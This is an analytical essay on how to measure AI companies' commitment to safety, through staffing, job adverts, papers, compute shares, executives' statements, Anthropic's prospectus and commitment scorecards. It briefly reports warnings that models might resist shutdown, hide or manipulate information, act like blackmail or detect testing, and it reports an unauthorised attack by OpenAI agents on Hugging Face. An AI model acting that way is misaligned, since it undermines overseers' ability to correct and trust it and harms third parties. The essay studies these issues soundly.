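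Whether the number or the share of safety staff matters more depends on the question. A researcher studying how a model might deceive its users is no less effective because the company has hired more salespeople. To judge whether safety work is keeping up with the danger, it makes more sense to compare the number of safety researchers with the number of researchers making models more powerful. Safety staff's share of the whole workforce is a better guide to their influence. A hundred people who care about catastrophic risk are hard to ignore in a company of 1,000, but in a company of 5,000 most of their colleagues may never have met one of them.

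The prospectus is the obvious place to look for an official count of safety staff. IBTimes UK reports the total workforce from it but gives no figure for safety staff. Rai, who worked from the amended version, doesn't give one either in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*.

Rai's article also suggests that headcounts are becoming a worse measure of how much work gets done. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, and the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic also says it increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits. Ten safety researchers with enough computing power may now run more tests than fifty could two years ago. But the researchers making models more powerful have the same help, so the balance between the two groups could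 stay the same or shift towards whichever group gets more chips.

### Job adverts

Companies that won't say whom they employ still have to advertise jobs. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied open jobs at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. The largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic was "go-to-market", which covers sales and related work, including technical staff who help customers use AI in their businesses.

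| Share of open jobs | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of that: helping customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | Not stated | 12% | Not stated | 7% |

The researchers also picked out jobs that suggested new products or showed how a company gets its computing power and data. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device and 21 for designing its own chips, while xAI wanted 27 people to produce or label training data. The researchers don't discuss a separate share for safety jobs. Some of these would presumably count as research, but an investigator who tracks criminals' use of a chatbot might not, and most of the research jobs may have nothing to do with safety.

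The 21 chip jobs made up 3% of OpenAI's listings, so the company had about 700 openings in all. About 50 of those would have been in research (7%) and nearly 200 in sales (28%). Even if half of the research jobs were for safety, which seems generous, OpenAI would have been looking for about 25 safety researchers and eight times as many people to sell and install its products.

Denain and Hutcheson warn, though, against treating these adverts as a count of staff. A team with 20 openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet. One advert for a research engineer could lead to ten hires, one or none. Adverts also don't show whether a post is new or a replacement, so a safety team that keeps losing people could look like one that is expanding.

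The number of adverts also depends on how long jobs take to fill. A company that hires ten researchers a month, each after a six-month search, and thirty salespeople a month, each after a two-month search, will have 60 adverts open for each role on any given day, although it is hiring three times as many salespeople. If safety researchers are as scarce as the recruitment argument assumes, their jobs probably stay open longer than most, and a count of adverts will exaggerate how many of them the company is hiring.

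Hiring salespeople lowers a company's safety share by increasing its total staff, which makes comparisons between companies unfair. Google DeepMind, for example, advertises few sales jobs because Google's existing sales staff handle Gemini. Suppose two companies do identical safety work, and each has 100 safety workers and 1,900 other researchers and engineers. If one also employs 2,000 salespeople while the other leaves selling to its parent company, their safety shares are 2.5% and 5%.

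### Published research

Papers are easier to check than job titles because anyone can read a published paper and judge whether it concerns safety. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a January 2026 count, used a model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 onwards, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023. For each company, it then fitted a curve to the yes-or-no results to estimate the chance that a publication from a given date was about safety.

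Anthropic's safety share fell clearly over the period, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. The author had expected Anthropic to be well ahead, but concluded that its reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so reclassifying one post could move a year's share by 17 percentage points. The companies' margins of error overlap or nearly do. The author also points out that a paper in Google DeepMind's index differs in kind from a post on a company's front page, and that OpenAI seems more selective about what it posts than Anthropic.

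A reader of *How much of AI labs research is safety* pointed out in the replies that the count had left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place where many of the company's safety posts appear. The author accepted that a second version would need to include it. The omission could explain some or all of the decline, depending on how much Anthropic moved to that blog in later years. The author had already suggested another innocent explanation, that the people who build products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had started to publish more.

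A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), avoids some of these problems. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an OpenAI model, o3-mini, to help them decide which papers concerned "safety and reliability" and sort these into eight subjects. They found 383 such papers from the companies and 795 from the universities.

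The paper lists 2,157 generative AI papers from companies and 6,104 from universities. These add up to its total of 9,439 only if safety papers are counted separately. Adding the companies' 383 safety papers should bring their total to 2,540, which would make their safety share about 15%, against about 12% for the universities. Dividing 383 by 2,157 would give the companies nearly 18%, which is probably wrong.

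Strauss and colleagues did more than the January count to make papers comparable. Many computer science papers have dozens of authors from several institutions, so for much of their analysis they credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. They also collected papers from the companies' own sites as well as from OpenAlex, a public research database that had no Anthropic papers. They didn't collect papers from Meta's site, and think they probably underestimated the companies' impact as a result.

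Their main finding is that companies' published safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to bias and other problems in products already on sale declined. By the end of the period, only universities were still giving much attention to ethics and bias. Just 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with a group of subjects that included persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and errors that could expose a company to lawsuits.

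Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives explain much of this trend, because a company has little to gain from showing that its product harms people. Someone mainly worried about catastrophic risk could see the same trend as good news, since much of the work on controlling powerful models is alignment and testing. Both readings fit the data. Research on present harms and research on future harms can move in opposite directions within the same total.

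Strauss and colleagues included the papers gathered in the 2024 mapping by Delaney and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They also counted policy research and studies of AI in use, and covered two more companies than the mapping did, over a period about twice as long.

| Study | Companies | Period | Safety publications found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 |
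| Strauss and colleagues | The same three, Meta and Microsoft | January 2020 to March 2025 | 383, about 15% of company papers on generative AI |
| *How much of AI labs research is safety* | The same three | OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2021, Google DeepMind from 2023, all to 2025 | Share falling at Anthropic, rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind |

None of the three covers research that companies keep to themselves, which is a serious problem for using papers to estimate the share of research devoted to safety. When a company publishes a method for making models more capable, rivals can copy it. Publishing safety research usually gives away less and may improve the company's reputation. Safety research therefore makes up a larger share of a company's published work than of all its research.

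A hypothetical company shows how much selective publication can distort a count of papers. It carries out 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects in a year, so 10% of its projects are on safety. It publishes 80 of the safety projects and 90 of the capabilities projects, so safety makes up 47% of its published projects. If the company becomes more secretive and publishes only 45 capabilities projects, that share rises to 64%, even though nobody has changed what they work on. If it becomes more open and publishes 180, the share falls to 31%.

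A second reader raised this objection to the January count. The reader argued that the important question is how much of the work on frontier language models is about safety, and that companies publish little of that work. The author wondered whether successful results might appear after about six months. The reader replied that companies rarely release research that would help improve a frontier model, though many are still good about publishing safety work that has commercial uses.

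Google DeepMind is harder to measure because it also does a great deal of science, and it has less reason to hide a paper on biology than one on training Gemini. If the invented company also published 500 scientific papers, its safety share would be 80 out of 670, or 12%. That is close to the true figure of 10% only by coincidence. Strauss and colleagues partly avoid this problem by searching for terms such as "language model" and "transformer", which excludes much unrelated science.

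Companies can hold back safety research too. The January author had heard from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that it was becoming harder to get resources or permission to publish. If that is right, a count of papers would understate their work, and a fall in that count might reflect lawyers' caution more than managers' priorities. A change in the share of a company's published papers that are about safety is informative only if its publication rules stayed about the same, which outsiders seldom know.

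### Computing power

It is harder for a company to exaggerate how much computing power it gives to safety than to relabel jobs or broaden its definition of safety research. Chips that are training a new product can't run safety experiments at the same time. The best-known promise of computing power for safety came in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. Mint describes the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing power for safety research.

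OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, for use over four years. Suppose this was 100 units. The team would have been due 20, or five a year if it used them evenly. If the company had 1,000 units by the end of the four years, it could have kept its promise while giving the team 2% of the total. A promise of 20% of all future computing power would have given the team 200 units.

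OpenAI seems not to have met even the smaller version of the commitment. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips and that the team had never come close to getting 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he resigned that month that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

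Fortune's sources were anonymous, while Leike put his name to a vaguer complaint, and the two accounts support each other. The pledge's four years had not passed, and it set no yearly schedule. But OpenAI had dissolved the team within a year of announcing the team, so the people who were supposed to use the computing power were no longer there.

More than two years later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed that AI companies report how much of their research AI carries out, how well they oversee AI agents (systems that act on their own for long stretches), and how they divide their computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that, by Anthropic's published figure, about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

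Reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni describes it as the safety share of computing power for research carried out by AI itself, and the Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* gives the same explanation. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a looser version, in which between 6% and 12% went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that research driven by AI used 12% of all research computing power, which would not measure safety work. Soni's version has more support. If it is right, Anthropic's AI agents used a larger share of their computing power for safety than the company as a whole did.

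The 6% is probably a low estimate. According to Soni, Anthropic classed computing power as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. This rule would exclude some research that other studies count as safety, such as work on human feedback, which made up 39% of the papers that Delaney and colleagues found. If the same proportion of Anthropic's safety computing went to work that served both purposes, counting it would raise the 6% to about 10%. The number of papers is a poor guide to computing power, though, because training a large model with human feedback can take far more computing power than studying a small one.

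The sample also covers only one week, which EconoTimes dates to 13–20 July. That week may be unusual, especially if a big experiment started or finished during it. The figure counts only computing power used for research, and serving customers takes a great deal on top of that. If research were half of Anthropic's total, safety would be 3% of the whole.

With those limits, 6% is close to the 5% at which each company starts in Gan's model of the AI race. It is well below the 20% that OpenAI promised, but that was a share of the computing power OpenAI had already secured by a certain date, while Anthropic reported a share of what it used for research in a week. A fair comparison would need both companies to report the same measure over the same period. Anthropic says it will embed outside evaluators to monitor figures like these, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic check how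 it sorts work into safety and capability.

Spending is even less visible. In September 2026, the Indian Express reported, based on Reuters' account of a draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic had not disclosed how much it spends on safety research. It added that the returns on that spending were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. This is the kind of trade-off assumed in the race model.

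## What companies say about catastrophic risk

Companies' statements about catastrophic risk are poor evidence of how much staff or computing power they devote to safety. But the statements are public and dated, and lawmakers, investors and job applicants act on them.

### Measuring public emphasis

Executives talk differently to senators, podcast hosts and investors, so comparing a 2023 podcast with a 2026 prospectus would mostly measure the difference between podcasts and prospectuses. The safest way to track changes in public emphasis is to compare one kind of document, written for one kind of reader, at several dates. The comparison should include every document of that kind, because people remember an alarming speech and forget the many product launches around it.

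The simplest measure is a count of terms such as "existential risk", usually per thousand words, so that a document doesn't score highly just for being long. Counting is fast and anyone can repeat it, but it misses stance: whether the writer endorses an idea, reports it or mocks it. Take two invented sentences:

- "Our models pose an existential risk, so we will delay the next one."
- "Existential risk is a fantasy, so we will release the next one today."

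Both sentences have 13 words and use the term once, so they get the same score. A blunter sentence saying that AI could kill everyone would score zero because it doesn't use the term.

Hand coding deals with this by having people read each passage and sort it using rules the researchers have written. The rules might cover who is worried, whether the danger depends on a condition, whether it comes from the company's own models, and whether the company promises to do anything. Two people usually code the same passages separately to test the rules, which are too vague if the two can't agree.

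Simple agreement can flatter them when the thing they are looking for is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 passages, and each marks 10 as the company's own assertion of existential risk. They agree on five of those and on 85 of the rest, which is 90% agreement. But two people who each marked 10 passages at random would already agree about 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), mostly on passages that neither marked. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

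κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44, well short of the 0.8 that many researchers want.

A language model can apply the same rules to thousands of documents, but a person still has to check a sample by hand. The researcher also needs to use the same model and instructions throughout, or a change in the coding could be mistaken for a change in the companies. The model may also come from a company under study, as when Strauss and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to sort research papers.

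### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI's tax returns are unusually useful for tracking how the company's statements change. American nonprofits describe their mission to the tax authority on the same form every year, so the audience and the question stay the same. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared the nine forms covering 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | Safety wording | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
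|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | Help the world "build safe AI technology" | Present |
| 2021 | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Present |
| 2022 and 2023 | The same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Present |
| 2024 | None | Absent |

The 2024 version says only that the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Gioino writes that every earlier filing contained the word "safely", but in her list it appears only in the forms for 2022 and 2023. The six before them used "safe". Searching only for "safely" would therefore miss six of the eight years in which the filings mentioned safety. The wording became slightly stronger in 2022, two years before the mention of safety was removed.

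Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the deletion, reads it as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety. The timing supports his reading, since OpenAI was restructuring to satisfy investors and removed the clause about financial return at the same time.

OpenAI replied that the words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal", and it still mentions safety when it discusses the mission online. A stronger point in its defence is that its charter, published in April 2018, already gave the mission in almost the same words, without "safely", and dealt with safety further down. The mission statement on the tax form also shrank from about 60 words to 13, losing the promise to spread AI's benefits widely and evenly as well as the promise of safety. It looks as though somebody replaced a long paragraph with the slogan the company had been using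 elsewhere for six years.

So the deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders changed their minds about danger in 2024. But that doesn't undermine Ebrahim's narrower complaint that, because neither the foundation's mission nor the company's now explicitly mentions safety, it will be hard to hold either board accountable for it.

### Executives and governments, 2023 to 2025

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. On 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read that sentence to Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered only about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators that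 employment was not Altman's worst fear. Altman responded that he feared the industry could do significant harm to the world.

At the hearing, the senator supplied the phrase about a threat to humanity's existence, and Altman's own version was milder than the one he had written eight years earlier. A coder would be needed to notice this, because a term count would show only that the hearing discussed such a threat. Altman was bolder on policy, proposing a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences.

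Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is unconditional and doesn't attribute the worry to other people. Later statements by the same executives seem more cautious, partly because someone else had drafted this one and they could only choose whether to sign it.

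Altman testified to senators again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee, at a hearing about winning the AI race. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful heavy-handed, European-style prior approval would be, Altman said it would be disastrous.

A coder could safely record that Altman moved from recommending government permission at the first hearing to opposing it at the second, which is more or less a reversal on licensing. But the 2023 proposal covered only the most capable models, and the hearings had different aims. The first committee was looking for dangers, while the second was looking for obstacles, and Cruz used the word "heavy-handed" in his question. Neither hearing shows whether Altman had also become less worried.

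The submissions to the White House's AI Action Plan allow a fairer comparison between companies, because they all wrote to the government in the same few weeks. In February 2025 the new administration asked the public what the plan should contain. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, for freedom to train on copyrighted material, and for help staying ahead of China. Google also asked for federal law to override state law, and for copyright exceptions. Anthropic predicted that AI matching Nobel prize winners in most fields could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It reported that its newest model was getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons, and asked the government to build up its ability to test models for national security risks.

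Anthropic was describing a catastrophic risk there, but in national security terms, which suited a government with little patience for talk of AI safety. A count of the words "existential" or "extinction" would have missed it. If companies describe the same worry in whatever terms the current government prefers, such counts will change with elections even when nobody's beliefs do. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to explain this way, because both were writing for the same government.

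### Annual reports and the law on risk factors

Companies listed on American exchanges must describe their main risks to investors every year, and these reports form a much larger set of comparable documents. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for keywords about AI risk and examined some of the results more closely. The share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Companies most often mentioned legal and competitive risks, though cyberattacks, fraud and technical failures were getting more attention. Many of the disclosures were generic.

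The trend is steep, but it reveals little about frontier AI companies, because few of the 7,000 companies build AI. Most buy it or fear it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic filed such reports in those years, because neither had sold shares to the public. No widely used data series tracks how often AI companies or their executives mention existential risk each year, so any claim about a long-term trend in what they say rests on comparing two or three documents at a time, as above.

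Lawyers influence the wording of risk factors, the section of a prospectus or annual report that lists what could go wrong. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company whose registration statement contains a materially false statement or leaves out something important, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Listing a risk takes almost no effort and gives the company some protection if the risk comes true, so the lists get long.

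Liability also affects how companies word their risk disclosures. American courts have let shareholders sue over risk factors that presented something that had already happened as a mere possibility, and Facebook faced such a case over the misuse of its users' data. Careful lawyers therefore write that an event has happened and may happen again. They have less reason to let a company say outright that its product is likely to kill people, because plaintiffs could quote the statement in a later lawsuit.

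Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published six weeks before Anthropic's prospectus, asked how the company's lawyers would handle a risk factor of this kind. The State of AI argues that Anthropic had been able to talk about existential risk for five years with little consequence, and even some benefit to its brand, but that it must answer in court for what it says in a prospectus. That liability does make the prospectus better evidence than a podcast that Anthropic considered the risk real enough to mention. But the law punishes companies more readily for leaving out a risk than for disclosing too much, so the mention alone can't show how worried anyone was.

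The rules on share sales can also make companies say less outside the prospectus. Anthropic declined to answer a columnist's questions about its prospectus, citing the quiet period that regulators impose around a sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). A drop in public statements during that period might reflect only legal advice.

### Anthropic's prospectus

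On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes its legal form, a public benefit corporation, as consistent with a commitment to AI safety, and directs readers to the risk factors from page 26. In that section, it warns that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse, copy or weaponise them or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* gives the fullest quotation. The Los Angeles Times quotes a second version, which has "society" in place of "humanity" and adds the condition "if not developed and deployed responsibly".

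Anthropic attributed the warning to researchers and policymakers, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. Nolan adds that Anthropic acknowledged the same concern "within our organization". So the company told investors that some of its own people share the worry, but it did not quite say that Anthropic, as a company, does.

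The sentence is also softer in two other ways. It is about advanced AI systems in general, not Claude specifically. And "catastrophic or existential" is a weaker claim than "existential", because it would still be true if the worst possible outcome were a very bad cyberattack.

Anthropic was more direct about its own models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that a September draft warned they might "resist shutdown", hide or manipulate information, or behave in ways resembling blackmail. Models may also notice when someone is testing them, which Anthropic called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". According to Nolan, Anthropic concedes in the final version that its ability to measure how well its models follow its intentions "may decline" as the models get better at concealment. These admissions are damaging for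 a company selling a product, and some are specific enough for an outsider to check.

Anthropic's IPO filing describes catastrophic risks in terms of harm to the business. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic as saying that if models improve faster than safeguards, the result could be "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". A disaster involving a rival's model could also hurt the company by turning the public against the whole industry. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes a warning that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. The focus on business harm reflects the purpose of risk factors, which is to tell investors how they could lose money, and need not imply that the company is callous.

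Most journalists who covered the document found it startling. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest from any company trying to go public. Hindustan Times, following Reuters, reported that few companies, if any, had ever suggested to investors that their product could lead to human extinction. David Hsu, a management professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk".

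Mowshowitz, who had followed Anthropic closely for years, had nearly the opposite impression. He wrote that existential risk appears briefly and "only in the passive voice", and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. He thought the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

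These readings conflict less than they seem to, because reporters were comparing Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, while Mowshowitz was comparing it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. His reading has some support. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. A year later Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade. His colleague Samuel Marks said, in a personal capacity, that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes both men.

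| Statement | Who holds the worry, going by the wording | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | The signatories | None | None |
| Amodei, September 2025 | Amodei | None | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | "We" | AI far beyond today's models | Over 10% in a decade |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 | Researchers, policymakers and people within Anthropic | Poor safeguards or irresponsible use | None in the warning itself |

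The percentages don't measure the same thing. Nolan gives Amodei's figure as 10% to 25% and describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Mint reports that Amodei was also counting severe misuse and the breakdown of social systems. Hubinger was referring to death. The table does show that statements lose the speaker, the number and the plain verb when companies put them in a prospectus.

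The length of Anthropic's risk section attracted as much comment as its wording. Boston 25 News counted 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, while Hindustan Times put SpaceX's at about 38 of 277, or 14%. Page counts are a crude measure, however. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common, and most of Anthropic's pages concern ordinary matters such as keeping staff and complying with regulations. Word counts need similar care. The Los Angeles Times found 42 uses of "Company Purpose", Anthropic's term for developing AI for humanity's benefit, and remarked drily that it must mean something important, but the repetition may only reflect the legal practice of using a defined term throughout a document.

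Anthropic also told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the forms this might take: investigations, selective use of the rules, worse treatment in government contracts, and visa decisions against its staff. The company added that influential politicians had already criticised its statements and that it expected to keep making them.

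Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so losing them would not matter much by itself. The larger fear was that hostility in Washington would put off customers and partners. If that fear was sincere, Anthropic expected its public warnings about AI risk to hurt its business, and continuing to issue them would be better evidence that it believes them than if it only stood to gain. But the warnings also help Anthropic, because some customers and many recruits like a company that talks publicly about risk.

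### Calls to slow down in 2026

Amodei's essays are the closest thing to a series by one author for one kind of reader. In the first of 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026), he described the dangers at length but also told readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He believed that when worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people got the most attention, and that their science-fiction language made a backlash inevitable.

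The journalist Kevin Roose, who visited Anthropic in 2023, found dread to be "a dominant theme" of his conversations there, in a passage that Willison quotes. By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for the same concern more calmly. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, summed up Amodei's message as a warning that AI might kill everyone and advice not to say so too plainly. He thought Amodei's criticism of more worried people was a caricature. Amodei's essay shows how measures of emphasis can mislead, since an author can choose to use fewer alarming words without becoming less alarmed.

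In June, days after filing confidentially for its share sale, Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentioned the post alongside an old accusation that Anthropic engages in "doom marketing", talking up the danger of its products to advertise their power.

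In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had always put a large part of its effort into addressing the risks, but that he no longer thought this was enough. He argued that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in what models can do to give prevention a chance to catch up. He named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the serious risks, and said commercial incentives made them worse.

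Two things had changed his mind, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. AI was becoming able to speed up the development of more AI, perhaps beyond what people could understand or control, and OpenAI's agents had carried out an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators continuing access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
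2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian states where possible, while recognising how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first. The "we" in "we must slow the pace" therefore means the industry, and it would be a mistake to code the sentence as a promise by Anthropic. Still, the sentence recommends a costly action more directly than the 2023 extinction statement or the January essay did.

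Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found reactions ranging from "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" to the complaint that pacing was nowhere near enough. If alarm attracts investors, the prospectus should have been the most alarming document, but Mowshowitz read it as among the mildest. Legal advice could explain some of that, so the marketing theory may still be right.

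Amodei was also less forthright in conversation than on paper. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei talked instead about a researcher who had just resigned, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". So8res is a severe critic, and a quick reply on television is a poor guide to anyone's considered view. But Hubinger had answered yes to much the same question that month, and a year earlier Amodei himself had said 25%, which most people would consider high.

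In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risks from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they are willing or required to hold a model back when something looks wrong. He rejected the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. He then proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had already done voluntarily towards them.

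In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz called this the "operational excellence" theory, which holds that safety mostly requires running a company well. He objected that Amodei asserts the theory without arguing for it, and added that Amodei has to believe it, since otherwise Anthropic's strategy of building powerful AI to set a good example would make no sense. Amodei also gives a little evidence for the recruitment account of safety work. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that after a few such messages those companies usually take more interest in the practice.

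OpenAI's public statements shifted in the same direction that autumn. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all expressed support for the September essay, Alberto reports, and Altman said that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Later in the year OpenAI published figures on its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and proposed it as a way for outsiders to track the pace of progress. It also published a post on how people might keep control of their future even if someone builds a superintelligence that follows instructions. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, thought the post was excellent. But OpenAI had still not agreed to let anyone limit its pace, eighteen months after Altman told senators in May 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous.

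## Scorecards of companies' written promises

Outsiders can compare a company's written promises with what it later does, but they can't check an essay or a speech this way because it mostly gives opinions. Since 2023, several groups have published scorecards that try to make this comparison for many companies at once.

### Turning a promise into points

A scorecard splits a promise into indicators, which are questions narrow enough for two people to answer the same way. The scorers decide what evidence would count as a yes, look for it and award points. They then add up the points using weights, which set how much each indicator counts toward the total.

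In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the Biden administration. They divided eight commitments into 30 indicators, each worth one point or nothing. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

In the seventh commitment, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research", protecting privacy and protecting children. The researchers turned each of these four parts into one indicator. Trust and safety teams deal mainly with abuse of a company's products.

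To earn the point for its trust and safety team, a company had to name it and show that the team had enough resources and authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection, a small chatbot company, did so. Google's team carried out ethics reviews and impact assessments before launches, and Inflection's could block malicious users. Microsoft had a responsible AI council and OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, but neither company had published evidence that it empowered a trust and safety team.

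The point for safety research was much easier to get. A company only had to produce some research, or some tools for building safeguards and running safety tests, and 12 of the 16 qualified. Apple qualified with papers such as one about making a model's language less toxic. OpenAI qualified by writing a policy, its Preparedness Framework.

| Company | Trust and safety team | Safety research | Privacy | Children | Score for the commitment |
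|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| OpenAI | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Apple | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Inflection | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

Anthropic and Apple score the same on this yes-or-no indicator, although safety research is a large part of what Anthropic publishes and a small part of what Apple publishes. A company could also cut its safety research by nine-tenths without losing the point. Inflection's point for its team rests on a policy from 2023. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so that team may no longer exist.

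Across all 30 indicators, the companies averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the promises better, in which case a high score doesn't show that signing changed what a company did.

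Some of the ranking depends on the weighting. Every indicator counts equally, so a commitment with seven indicators affects a company's score more than one with two. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, Microsoft would overtake Google, 74% to 72%.

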